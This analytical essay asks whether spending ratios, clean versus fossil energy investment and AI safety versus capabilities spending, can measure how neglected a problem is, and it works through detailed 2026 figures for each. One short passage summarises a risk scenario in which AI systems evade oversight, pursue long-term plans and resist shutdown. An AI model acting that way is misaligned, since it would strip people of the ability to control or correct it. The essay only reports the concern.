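# Clean-to-Fossil Investment and Safety-to-Capabilities Spending as Measures of Neglectedness

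## The two ratios and the question they raise

Neglectedness is a rough measure of how few resources already go to a problem. Donors and people choosing careers use it to estimate how much one more dollar or worker would achieve. Some of them judge it by comparing spending on reducing a problem with spending on whatever causes it. This comparison gives very different results for climate change and AI.

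The International Energy Agency's yearly survey, *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), projects that the world will invest about $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2026 and about $1.2 trillion in fossil fuels. In AI, by one count, companies spend about $400 on building the technology for each dollar that goes to making it safe. The 2026 giving that Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists for 13 funders adds up to roughly $1.85 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion, as *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also reports.

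That count is crude on both sides, since it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and includes Amazon's spending outside its cloud business. Other estimates also put capabilities spending above safety spending. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a ratio between 200 and 1,200. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, cited 2,000 from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in a podcast interview that Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* summarises.

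Commentators draw large conclusions from both ratios. In *IEA World Energy Investment 2026*, a comment for the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, Redmond-King (2026) cites clean energy's two-to-one lead as a sign that the move away from fossil fuels is keeping its momentum. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) likens investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems, and she finds the imbalance disturbing. It is far from obvious that we can legitimately divide one ratio by the other and conclude that AI safety is about 700 times as neglected as climate change.

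### How the money leads to harm

Investment in fossil fuels pays for wells, mines, pipelines and export terminals, which owners usually run for decades. Money spent now therefore partly determines how much heat-trapping carbon dioxide people will emit in the 2040s. Fossil fuels still supply about 80% of the world's energy, which OGN News' *Clean energy overtakes fossils in investment* (2026) attributes to past infrastructure. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) notes that some Asian countries may now keep old coal plants running for longer.

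The harm from advanced AI that most worries some researchers has not happened. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises how, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people could lose control of AI systems that had learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. ASIS, an association of security professionals, adds from the same report that regaining control could be costly or impossible. It also notes that some experts call the scenario implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development will speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

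### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Someone deciding where to give a million dollars, or what to work on for the next forty years, has to compare problems that have almost nothing in common. Ideally, they would estimate how much good an extra dollar does for each problem and pick the highest. Nobody can estimate that well in one step, so Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, devised a framework that splits the estimate into parts. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, later developed a quantitative version, and its article *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each part in plain English.

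Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. In 80,000 Hours' example, cancer is a larger problem than malaria because it causes 8% of the world's ill health, while malaria causes 2.7%. For AI, estimates of scale vary enormously. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Anyone who agrees with Christiano will rank AI near the top by scale, anyone who finds the scenario implausible will rank it much lower, and more careful spending figures won't settle that disagreement.

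Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Ageing shows why this factor matters. It causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes work on preventing its physical causes. But many scientists believe that it is very hard to do anything about, which is a serious reason to work on something else.

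80,000 Hours measures neglectedness by how many people or dollars are already devoted to a problem. It expects diminishing returns because people tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving later arrivals less to do that is both cheap and useful. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor may have trouble finding a gap to fill. 80,000 Hours compares the roughly $300 billion the world spends each year on global health with the less than $100 million it spends on tackling factory farming, and concludes that factory farming is more than a thousand times as neglected. Multiplying the three factors gives an estimate of the good done per extra dollar.

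80,000 Hours warns that low spending on a problem is an encouraging sign only if other people have ignored it for bad reasons, such as caring too little about future generations. If they have looked hard at the problem and found nothing worth funding, low spending is not a reason to fund it. 80,000 Hours also warns that a narrowly defined problem such as malaria tends to look more pressing than a broad one such as global health, and someone could exploit this to promote a favourite cause. The headline ratio treats climate change very broadly, since the $2.2 trillion covers electricity grids, nuclear power and efficiency as well as wind and solar, while AI safety covers a much narrower range of activity.

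80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people who are consciously trying to solve the problem, and accounts for the useful by-products of other work in its estimate of tractability. Much clean energy investment is probably a by-product in this sense. The IEA explains the 2026 figures largely in terms of energy security, with importing countries turning to renewables and nuclear power because a war has closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Direct effort on climate change would presumably come to well below $2.2 trillion.

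None of this guidance counts money spent on the other side. 80,000 Hours' scale for neglectedness runs from 12 points, for a problem that receives $100,000 a year or less, to zero, for one that receives $100 billion, and drops two points for each tenfold increase in funding. AI safety, at $1.85 billion, would get between three and four points. Clean energy receives too much to fit on the scale. AI safety's score would stay the same if AI companies doubled their budgets or closed. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on an earlier version of 80,000 Hours' article, criticises the definitions of solvability and neglectedness and argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

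### Terms for the two kinds of money

Remedial spending is money spent on reducing a problem, such as clean energy investment for climate change or safety work for AI risk. Driver spending is money spent on activity that causes or worsens the problem, such as fossil fuel investment or building more capable AI. Calling this spending a driver doesn't mean that the spender intends the harm. Oil companies drill to sell oil, and Google builds data centres to sell computing. Driver spending on one problem can also increase driver spending on another. Orders for new gas-fired power plants reached a 25-year high in 2025, and the IEA gives demand from data centres as a significant reason.

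AI safety spending is money for research, testing and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from AI. People who estimate it disagree about what to count, so a figure is of little use without a list of what it includes. Capabilities spending is money for making AI systems more powerful. It can mean research and development alone or, more broadly, all capital expenditure by AI companies.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as power plants, oil wells, data centres and chips, whose lifespans vary widely. In remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, Google said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest to data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Safety spending goes largely to salaries and research grants, which are not capex,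 so the figure of 400 compares two different kinds of spending.

From here on, spending ratios put remedial spending first. The energy ratio is therefore about 1.8 to 1, and the AI ratio, on the count above, is about 1 to 400. Writers on AI often reverse the order. Globaia, for example, gives its range as 200–1,200 to 1, with capabilities first, which a reader used to the energy statistics could misread as safety spending far exceeding capabilities spending.

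The last distinction is between average and marginal value. The average value of spending on a problem is all the good it has done divided by all the dollars spent. Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar. Childhood immunisation has a very high average value because spending on it has saved a great many lives, but the next dollar could still do little if most children who are easy to reach are already vaccinated. Someone deciding where to give needs to know the marginal value. Both headline ratios are calculated from totals, and much of the disagreement about them is over what, if anything, we can infer from a total about the value of the next dollar.

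### Two rivers

Dividing the two spending ratios makes AI safety about 700 times as neglected as climate change. Ignoring driver spending and comparing only remedial spending, $2.2 trillion for climate change and $1.85 billion for AI safety, gives a factor of about 1,200. The two results are this close only because the driver totals are of similar size, at $1.2 trillion for climate change and about $730 billion for AI. When driver spending differs a lot between two problems, the two methods give very different results.

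Suppose two polluted rivers are the same length and have the same number of people living along them. Charities and local councils spend $10 million a year on cleaning each river. Factory owners invest $5 million a year in plants that discharge waste into the first river and $500 million a year in plants that discharge waste into the second. The ratio of cleanup spending to polluting investment is 2 to 1 for the first river and 1 to 50 for the second. Which river is more neglected?

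The two rivers tie on clean-up spending, at $10 million each. People who live on the second river would find that odd, because their clean-up crews have the same budget and far more new factories to contend with. Still, a donor's next dollar could do more good on either river. So much waste is arriving on the second that the cheapest and most useful filters may still be unfunded. But next year's factories there may undo whatever her dollar achieves, in which case it would do more good on the first river, where clean water stays clean. The hundredfold difference in factory investment may not match the difference in pollution, either. If the second river's factories make expensive electronics and the first river's tan leather, $500 million of investment might produce less pollution than $5 million does. Neither the three spending figures nor the word "neglected" settles these questions.

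The same difficulty arises when measuring a single problem over time. Fitzgerald reports that the four big technology companies spent 84% more on capex in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If safety budgets had stayed flat over that year, AI safety would have become nearly twice as neglected by the spending ratio, but no more neglected by a count of safety spending alone.

There are three main positions on how to handle this. The first is that neglectedness depends only on the money spent on solving a problem, and that the money driving the problem affects, at most, the estimates of scale and tractability. The second is that remedial spending should be weighed against the spending that drives the problem, since the same safety budget may buy less protection when there are more and more systems to make safe. The third is that the energy and AI ratios are too different to compare,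 because a safety team cannot replace a data centre the way a solar farm can replace a coal plant.

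## How the clean-to-fossil investment ratio is measured

The energy ratio is far better documented than the AI ratio. The IEA, an intergovernmental body, describes its method in some detail in *World Energy Investment 2026*. But its figure of 1.8 to 1 depends on what counts as investment and what counts as clean. Other defensible definitions give ratios from about 0.75 to 1 up to 2.2 to 1.

### What the IEA counts

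The IEA's *Tracking energy investment* (2026) defines investment as capital expenditure. For a power plant, the IEA spreads the cost evenly over the years from the final decision to build through the start of operation. If a company decides in 2025 to build a $900 million wind farm that starts up in 2027, the IEA counts $300 million in each of the three years. For oil and gas, it counts the money when companies spend it, including spending to maintain output from existing fields. Much of any year's total therefore comes from decisions made in earlier years. The IEA estimates that investors committed around three quarters of 2026 investment well before the war in the Middle East began.

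The IEA leaves out research and development, operating and maintenance costs, financing costs, and mergers and acquisitions. Leaving out operating costs probably raises the ratio, because construction is a much larger share of the lifetime cost of a solar or wind farm than of a gas plant, which needs fuel for decades. The effect is smaller than the fuel bills suggest, because part of each bill pays for wells and pipelines, which the IEA counts as gas investment. Leaving out interest payments lowers the ratio, since clean projects need more money up front.

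Efficiency is harder to count, because people who buy fridges and cars don't usually think of themselves as investing in energy. The IEA counts only the extra money a buyer pays for equipment that is more efficient than the local market average. It treats fuel switching similarly. If a family pays $12,000 for a heat pump when a gas boiler would have cost $5,000, the IEA would count $7,000 as clean investment. If the heat pump cost $4,000, the IEA would count nothing, because it excludes switches that reduce spending.

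The IEA classes all end-use investment, meaning spending on things that use energy rather than produce or deliver it, as clean. Petrol cars and gas boilers don't appear in the fossil total, although they commit their owners to burning fuel for years. Spending by energy users can therefore raise the ratio but never lower it. The IEA also lists fuel efficiency in road vehicles as an efficiency measure, so the extra cost of an economical diesel lorry can count as clean energy investment. The IEA concedes that its efficiency estimate "is not definitive" and says it includes the figure to allow comparison with investment in supply.

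### The 2026 figures

The IEA gives most of the components of the 2026 projection directly.

| Clean energy | $ billion | Fossil fuels | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable power | 665 | Oil | just under 500 |
| Electricity grids | 550 | Natural gas | 330 |
| Electrification of end uses | about 400 | Fossil-fuelled power plants | about 200 |
| Efficiency | 350 | Coal | 180 |
| Battery storage | over 100 | | |
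| Nuclear power | over 80 | | |
| Low-emissions fuels | about 30 | | |
| Total | 2,200 | Total | 1,200 |

Two entries come from subtraction. The IEA expects $1.6 trillion of investment in electricity supply and infrastructure, and $2 trillion when end-use electrification is included, so end-use electrification accounts for about $400 billion. Renewables, nuclear power, grids and storage account for roughly $1.4 trillion of the $1.6 trillion, which leaves about $200 billion for plants that burn fossil fuels. The IEA expects nearly $120 billion of that to go to gas-fired plants. A coal or gas plant that captures its carbon dioxide counts as clean.

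Rounding in the totals alone would allow a ratio anywhere from 1.7 to almost 2, which matters when comparing years. The IEA titled a 2024 summary *The world now invests almost twice as much in clean energy*. Its 2025 edition put investment at $2.2 trillion for clean energy and $1.1 trillion for fossil fuels, as Energymagz (2025) reported, a ratio of 2 to 1. The 2026 figures give 1.8 to 1. The IEA revises its estimates and changes the base year for inflation between editions, so the apparent fall may not be real. But these headline figures show no sign that the ratio has risen since 2024.

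The ratio rose a great deal over the previous decade. According to Energymagz, the IEA found that investment in fossil fuels was 30% higher than investment in electricity ten years before 2025, but by 2025 electricity investment was 50% higher than investment in fossil fuel supply. In the 2026 figures, electricity's lead is closer to 60%. This comparison doesn't fully separate clean from fossil investment, because the electricity total includes coal and gas plants.

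Clean spending has grown, but fossil spending hasn't fallen much lately. The IEA says investment in fuels has held at around $1 trillion a year since 2023. Oil investment is falling for the third year in a row, but gas investment is at its highest in a decade and coal investment is at its highest since 2012. Renewable power spending has fallen since 2024, partly because solar panels got cheaper and partly because China and the United States changed their policies. Grids and storage now account for much of the growth in clean spending.

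### Moving the boundary

Grids are the largest item whose classification is debatable, because a new power line may carry electricity from a wind farm, a coal plant or both. The argument for counting grids as clean is that electric cars, heat pumps, and wind and solar farms in remote places all need more grid capacity. The argument against is that a country with growing demand for electricity would need new power lines however it generated its power.

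The table below keeps fossil investment at $1.2 trillion and changes only what counts as clean.

| What counts as clean | $ trillion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the IEA includes | 2.2 | 1.8 to 1 |
| All but grids | 1.65 | 1.4 to 1 |
| All but efficiency and electrification | 1.45 | 1.2 to 1 |
| All but grids and efficiency | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1 |
| All but grids, efficiency and electrification | 0.9 | 0.75 to 1 |

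Excluding all grid spending is too strict. A compromise is to split it in the same proportion as spending on power plants, more than 70% of which goes to low-emissions sources. Moving 30% of grid spending, or $165 billion, to the fossil side gives a clean-to-fossil ratio of about 1.5 to 1.

The IEA's treatment of end uses seems harder to defend, at least for a ratio of remedial to driver spending. Such a ratio should count the extra cost of an electric car on one side and the cost of a petrol car on the other, or leave both out. The IEA's approach is reasonable in a survey of where energy money goes, which is what *World Energy Investment* is, but it becomes a problem when people divide one total by the other. Without end uses, the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1.

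### BloombergNEF's supply-only measure

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm owned by Bloomberg, does remove them. *Investment Requirements of a Low-Carbon World* (Lubis, Doherty and Young, 2022) defines the firm's "energy supply investment ratio". The low-carbon side covers clean power plants, storage, grids, hydrogen and carbon capture. The fossil side covers extracting, processing and transporting coal, oil and gas, plus power plants that burn them without capturing the carbon. The analyst Trina White says in Inside Climate News's *Global Energy Transition Investment Grew in 2025 Despite Major Obstacles* (2026) that the goal is a "near apples-to-apples" comparison. In the same article, Femke Nijsse of the University of Exeter criticises BloombergNEF for leaving out public transport and walking infrastructure, which reduce demand for fossil fuels, though she accepts that this spending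 is hard to estimate.

On this measure, the world spent $1.293 trillion on clean supply in 2025 and $1.191 trillion on fossil supply, a ratio of 1.09 to 1. Clean investment exceeded fossil investment by $102 billion, up from $85 billion in 2024, according to BloombergNEF (2026). About half of that increase came from a $9 billion fall in fossil investment.

BloombergNEF's ratio is far below the IEA's 1.8 to 1 mainly because the IEA also counts roughly $750 billion of spending on efficiency and electrification. Their fossil totals are both about $1.2 trillion, since BloombergNEF takes its fossil figures from the IEA. Without efficiency and electrification, the IEA's clean total is still about $150 billion higher, but it is for 2026 and BloombergNEF's is for 2025. The IEA expects grid spending to grow by nearly 20% in 2026, which puts its 2025 figure at around $460 billion, close to BloombergNEF's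 $483 billion. They disagree about nuclear power, where the IEA puts annual investment at more than $80 billion and BloombergNEF puts it at $36 billion.

BloombergNEF also publishes a broader total for "energy transition investment", which reached $2.3 trillion in 2025 and is easy to confuse with the IEA's $2.2 trillion. It includes $893 billion for electric vehicles and charging, more than twice the $400 billion the IEA counts for all end-use electrification, presumably because BloombergNEF counts the whole price of the car. Using BloombergNEF's figure instead would raise the IEA's ratio to about 2.2 to 1, but the fossil side would again leave out spending on petrol cars.

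The supply-only measure covers a longer period. Lubis and colleagues calculated from IEA data that the ratio averaged about 0.5 in 2011–2015 and 0.7 in 2016–2020. It reached 0.97 in 2020, mainly because oil and gas prices crashed and companies cut spending, and fell back to about 0.9 in 2022.

It is less clear when clean supply overtook fossil supply. White, Loughead and colleagues' *Third Annual Energy Supply Investment and Banking Ratios* put this in 2023, with a ratio of 1.11 to 1. A year later, BloombergNEF's *Bank Financing Shows Little Progress on Climate Goals* (2025) gave a ratio of 1.06 to 1 for 2024 and said clean supply was ahead for the first time. Izadi's *AI時代・地政学的緊張の高まりとGXの現状* (2026), a BloombergNEF presentation to a Tokyo government panel, has a more recent series in which the 2023 figures are almost equal, at $1,141 billion for clean supply and $1,145 billion for fossil supply.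 The difference may come from the data, since BloombergNEF based its earlier ratios on IEA figures for both sides and Izadi credits the IEA only for the fossil side. The 2023 ratio is 0.11 lower in Izadi's series than in the *Third Annual* report, a change larger than clean supply's lead in 2025, so the exact crossover year is too uncertain to put much weight on.

### The 4 to 1 benchmark

BloombergNEF says the ratio of clean to fossil investment needs to average 4 to 1 over 2021–2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, so a ratio above 1 to 1 can still be too low to meet that goal.

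Lubis and colleagues derived this ratio at the request of the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a coalition of financial institutions. They used seven published scenarios, which are modelled paths for the world's energy system consistent with the 1.5°C limit or with net-zero emissions. One came from the IEA, two from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, and four from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For each scenario, they divided low-carbon supply investment in 2021–2030 by fossil supply investment. The ratios ranged from 2.3 to 5.7, with a median of 3.58 and a mean of 3.75, which they rounded up to 4. The same method gives about 6 to 1 for the 2030s and 10 to 1 for the 2040s.

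The 4 to 1 ratio is a rounded average of a few models, and Lubis and colleagues say they did not try to judge how credible the scenarios are. The IEA's own net-zero scenario requires only 3 to 1. BloombergNEF's 2022 net-zero scenario requires 2.9 to 1, according to Nairametrics' *For every $1 invested in fossil fuels, $2.9 should go to clean* (2022).

The amounts of money behind the ratios vary even more. In the IPCC scenario with the lowest ratio, 2.3 to 1, people use far less energy, and the world invests $15.2 trillion in energy supply over the decade, in 2019 dollars. Clean supply gets just over $1 trillion a year, close to what the world spends now, while fossil supply gets under $0.5 trillion, less than half its present level. The scenario with the highest ratio relies on rapid electrification and needs about $4.2 trillion a year for clean supply. Lubis and colleagues see an advantage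 in using ratios because they even out differences in population, economic growth and energy demand. But a ratio of 4 to 1 doesn't show whether the world should build much more clean energy or build less of everything else.

Even the least demanding of these scenarios requires a ratio above 2 to 1, and none has a threshold at 1 to 1. In 2022, Lubis and colleagues calculated that the ratio would have to rise by about 0.7 a year for the decade to match these scenarios. In Izadi's series, it rose from 0.93 in 2022 to 1.09 in 2025, or about 0.05 a year. The ratio of total clean to total fossil investment in that series was almost exactly 1 to 1 for the first half of the decade, 2021–2025. If fossil investment stays at its 2025 level, clean supply investment would have to average about $8 trillion a year from 2026 to 2030 for the whole decade to reach 4 to 1. That is more than six times the 2025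 amount and very unlikely.

The benchmark excludes end uses, so the ratio to compare with it is 1.09 to 1. Using the IEA's 1.8 to 1 would wrongly suggest that the world is nearly halfway there. A looser limit than 1.5°C would presumably have a lower benchmark, but Lubis and colleagues didn't calculate one.

BankTrack's *Energy supply financing ratios* describes a call by the campaign group Reclaim Finance for banks to reach a financing ratio of 6 to 1 by 2030. That is lower than the 6.9 to 1 investment ratio that BloombergNEF's straight-line path to its median scenario would reach by then.

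### Differences between regions

The world ratio averages over large regional differences. For 2022, BloombergNEF's *Regional Investment in Low-Carbon Energy Is Short of Net-Zero Path* (2023) gives ratios of 1.7 to 1 in Europe, 1.6 to 1 in China and 0.9 to 1 in North America. In the Middle East, clean supply received only a fraction of the investment that oil and gas did. The IEA's 2026 projections imply roughly 0.9 to 1 in Latin America, with just over $90 billion for clean energy and more than $100 billion for fossil fuel supply, and about 0.8 to 1 in Africa. Africa has 20% of the world's people and, according to the IEA's *Global energy investment set to rise to $3.3 trillion in 2025* (2025), received 2% of global clean energy investment.

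A regional ratio depends heavily on where fuel is extracted. Europe imports much of its oil and gas, so investment in the wells that supply it counts towards other regions' totals. BloombergNEF's benchmarks therefore differ by region. China needs to average over 10 to 1 this decade and Europe 6.5 to 1, so a ratio of 1 to 1 would be far too low in either. It would be acceptable in Kazakhstan, because the benchmark for Eurasia is only 0.9 to 1, which reflects the scenarios' assumption that exporters will keep exporting.

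Looking only at power plants avoids some of this, since most countries build their own. India now invests $3 in renewables and nuclear power for every $1 in fossil-fuel power, up from $1.50 five years ago, according to the IEA's 2026 report as quoted in TaiyangNews' *IEA Projects $1Bn/Day Global Solar Investment In 2026* (2026).

### What a dollar buys

All these ratios compare dollars, and a dollar buys much more clean equipment than it used to. According to the IEA, adding a gigawatt of solar capacity cost about $3 billion in 2015 and costs about $0.7 billion now. In full sun, a gigawatt of solar panels produces roughly as much power as a large nuclear reactor. Solar investment a little more than doubled, from $170 billion in 2015 to $400 billion in 2025, while the capacity added each year grew almost tenfold.

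Most of that growth does not show up in spending figures. At $0.7 billion a gigawatt, the $365 billion that the IEA expects to be invested in solar in 2026 would buy about 520 gigawatts. The same capacity would have cost nearly $1.6 trillion at 2015 prices. Using 2015 prices for solar alone would raise the IEA's ratio from 1.8 to about 2.8. That overstates the correction because oil and gas projects have also become cheaper, but the IEA says costs fell most for renewables and batteries.

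Falling electric car prices reduce the IEA's figure for clean end-use investment, because the IEA counts only the extra cost of an electric car over a petrol one. Once the two cost the same, a driver who switches will add nothing to the figure, however much petrol she saves.

Grids are an exception, because part of the nearly 20% rise in grid spending in 2026 comes from shortages that have pushed up the price of transformers and cables. The extra money therefore buys less new capacity than the increase suggests. Price changes also complicate the 4 to 1 benchmark, because it comes from scenarios published between 2018 and 2022. If solar panels and batteries have become cheaper than the modellers assumed, the world could build the same equipment for less and meet the same climate goal at a lower ratio.

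## How the safety-to-capabilities spending ratio is estimated

No official body tracks AI spending the way the IEA tracks energy investment, so anyone estimating the ratio of safety to capabilities spending has to rely on grant lists, company accounts and guesswork. For 2026, reasonable choices give ratios from about 1:24 to about 1:600. Most of that spread depends on whether the estimate compares safety spending with spending on data centres or with research budgets, and on how much it allows for the safety work that AI companies do themselves.

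### Philanthropy

Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, keeps a running list of AI safety funders. These figures, in millions of dollars, are from its bulletin of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
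| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and its figure of $1 billion is probably too high. It is allocating that amount to catastrophic risks of all kinds, including biosecurity as well as AI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, so both figures can be right only if Coefficient, which works in a dozen areas, gives very little outside global health and catastrophic risks.

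Outsiders can identify grants worth about half of the $1 billion. By 1 November, Coefficient's public database listed $287 million of 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund tracks. Manifund also names about $240 million in grants that the database leaves out, which brings the total to about $527 million. These grants are $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Totals for past years can also change; the 2025 total for one of the two funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks.

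Several other 2026 figures are targets or plans. Longview's $200 million was a target in recruitment material that it has since taken down. Astralis had raised $60 million of its $100 million by August. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". It has not published a list of the grants, and the programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that includes its giving to animal welfare.

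A more cautious total would use $527 million for Coefficient, $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation and $60 million for Astralis, and keep the other rows unchanged. That would lower 2026 philanthropy from $1.85 billion to $1.22 billion.

Some money may be counted twice, but the overlaps that can be checked are small. BlueDot Impact, one of the five smaller funders, gets much of its money from Coefficient. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and another small fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Removing all of BlueDot's $11 million and the other two amounts would cut the total by less than 1%. Longview is harder to check because it mostly advises other donors on where to give, and some of them may have their own rows.

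The list also leaves out some funding. The Future of Life Institute gave $7 million in 2025, and the chip maker Nvidia has promised British safety and security researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, covers more than 800 funders, but it relies on best guesses for those that don't report their giving. The Tactical Opportunities Fund's 2026 giving is listed as $25 million in Trace and $40 million in the bulletin.

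### Government money

Governments pay for AI safety through institutes that test models and through research grants, but their spending is hard to separate from that of other funders. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the funders on Manifund's list. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, a programme that offers universities about $1.5 million per project for work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

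The $250 million allowance for all governments is a guess, but it doesn't change the ratio much. Adding it to the $1.85 billion in other safety spending moves the ratio of safety spending to the four big technology companies' capex from 1 to 395 to 1 to 348. Doubling the allowance gives 1 to 311. Settling what Coefficient's $1 billion pays for would matter more than getting the government figure right.

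### What capex includes and leaves out

The usual figure for capabilities spending is the forecast 2026 capital spending of four companies. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the forecasts as about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The midpoint of the total is $730 billion.

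Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, because Amazon also builds warehouses and buys delivery equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion of capex, or 65%, on Fitzgerald's figures. Applying that share to the whole year removes about $77 billion and leaves a four-company total of roughly $650 billion. This still overstates AI spending, because AWS also hosts ordinary websites and databases. If only half of AWS's capex were for AI, the total would fall by another $70 billion. Google's spending needs less correction, since the company said the vast majority of its third-quarter capex went on technical infrastructure to support its investments in AI.

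The capex total for the four companies also omits some spending. It excludes Oracle, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* adds in its capex series, as well as SpaceXAI and specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave. It also excludes data centres that a company rents. For example, Meta is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings once they are ready.

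China is the most obvious omission, but including it would probably change little. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts America's lead in AI computing power at about nine to one. If spending were proportional to computing power, China would add about a ninth, or $81 billion, to a $730 billion total. That would nearly offset the $77 billion included for Amazon's warehouses and other non-cloud spending. The true addition could be larger, because American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and they may therefore pay more for each unit of computing power.

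OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from the big four. Adding the two labs' computing bills to the capex total would therefore count the same data centres twice, once when Microsoft or Amazon builds them and again when a lab pays to use them.

### What the labs spend on research

Research and development (R&D) spending at the leading AI labs, the narrower measure of driver spending, is much harder to find out. But Anthropic disclosed a good deal in October 2026 in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

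Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the 2026 money went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. Spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

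Epoch AI, the research group that You works for, has broken down the full costs of three labs. Anthropic's came to $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion for R&D computing, $2.7 billion for running models for customers and $2.9 billion for staff. R&D therefore took 60% of its computing budget. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai spent 79% and 95% of their much smaller computing budgets on R&D. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D computing in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months.

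If Anthropic's computing bill rises a little in the fourth quarter, it will reach about $30 billion for 2026, of which the 60% R&D share is $18 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and the same share gives $30 billion. Together, the two labs would spend roughly $48 billion on R&D computing.

The other three leading labs belong to larger companies, which makes their budgets hard to isolate. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI says it isn't clear that their frontier labs use even half of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million. Meta probably had less than the leader, and SpaceXAI probably came fifth. If Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together spend as much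 as OpenAI and Anthropic, the total for all five is about $100 billion. That estimate could easily be a third too high or too low, and it leaves out researchers' salaries.

A narrower measure would count only the final training runs that produce released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of it went to those runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. If the same share held for all five labs in 2026, final runs would cost $10 billion, and philanthropic safety spending would be almost a fifth of that. This is a poor measure of driver spending, because labs learn from the experiments how to make models more capable. But stories about AI often cite the cost of a single training run, and anyone who compares safety budgets with that cost will think the imbalance is mild.

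### The labs' own safety work

AI companies employ people to study how models could deceive their users, to test models before release and to build monitoring systems. The companies largely don't disclose what this work costs. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending has lines for computing and staff but none for safety.

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a company with a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. This duty doesn't indicate how large its safety budget is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company seeking investors has some reason to do that, so the prospectus may understate how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

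One way to guess safety spending is from headcount. Olson estimates that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and a large airliner holds about 300 passengers. If each safety employee costs $1 million a year, together they cost $300 million, which would add only a sixth to the philanthropic total.

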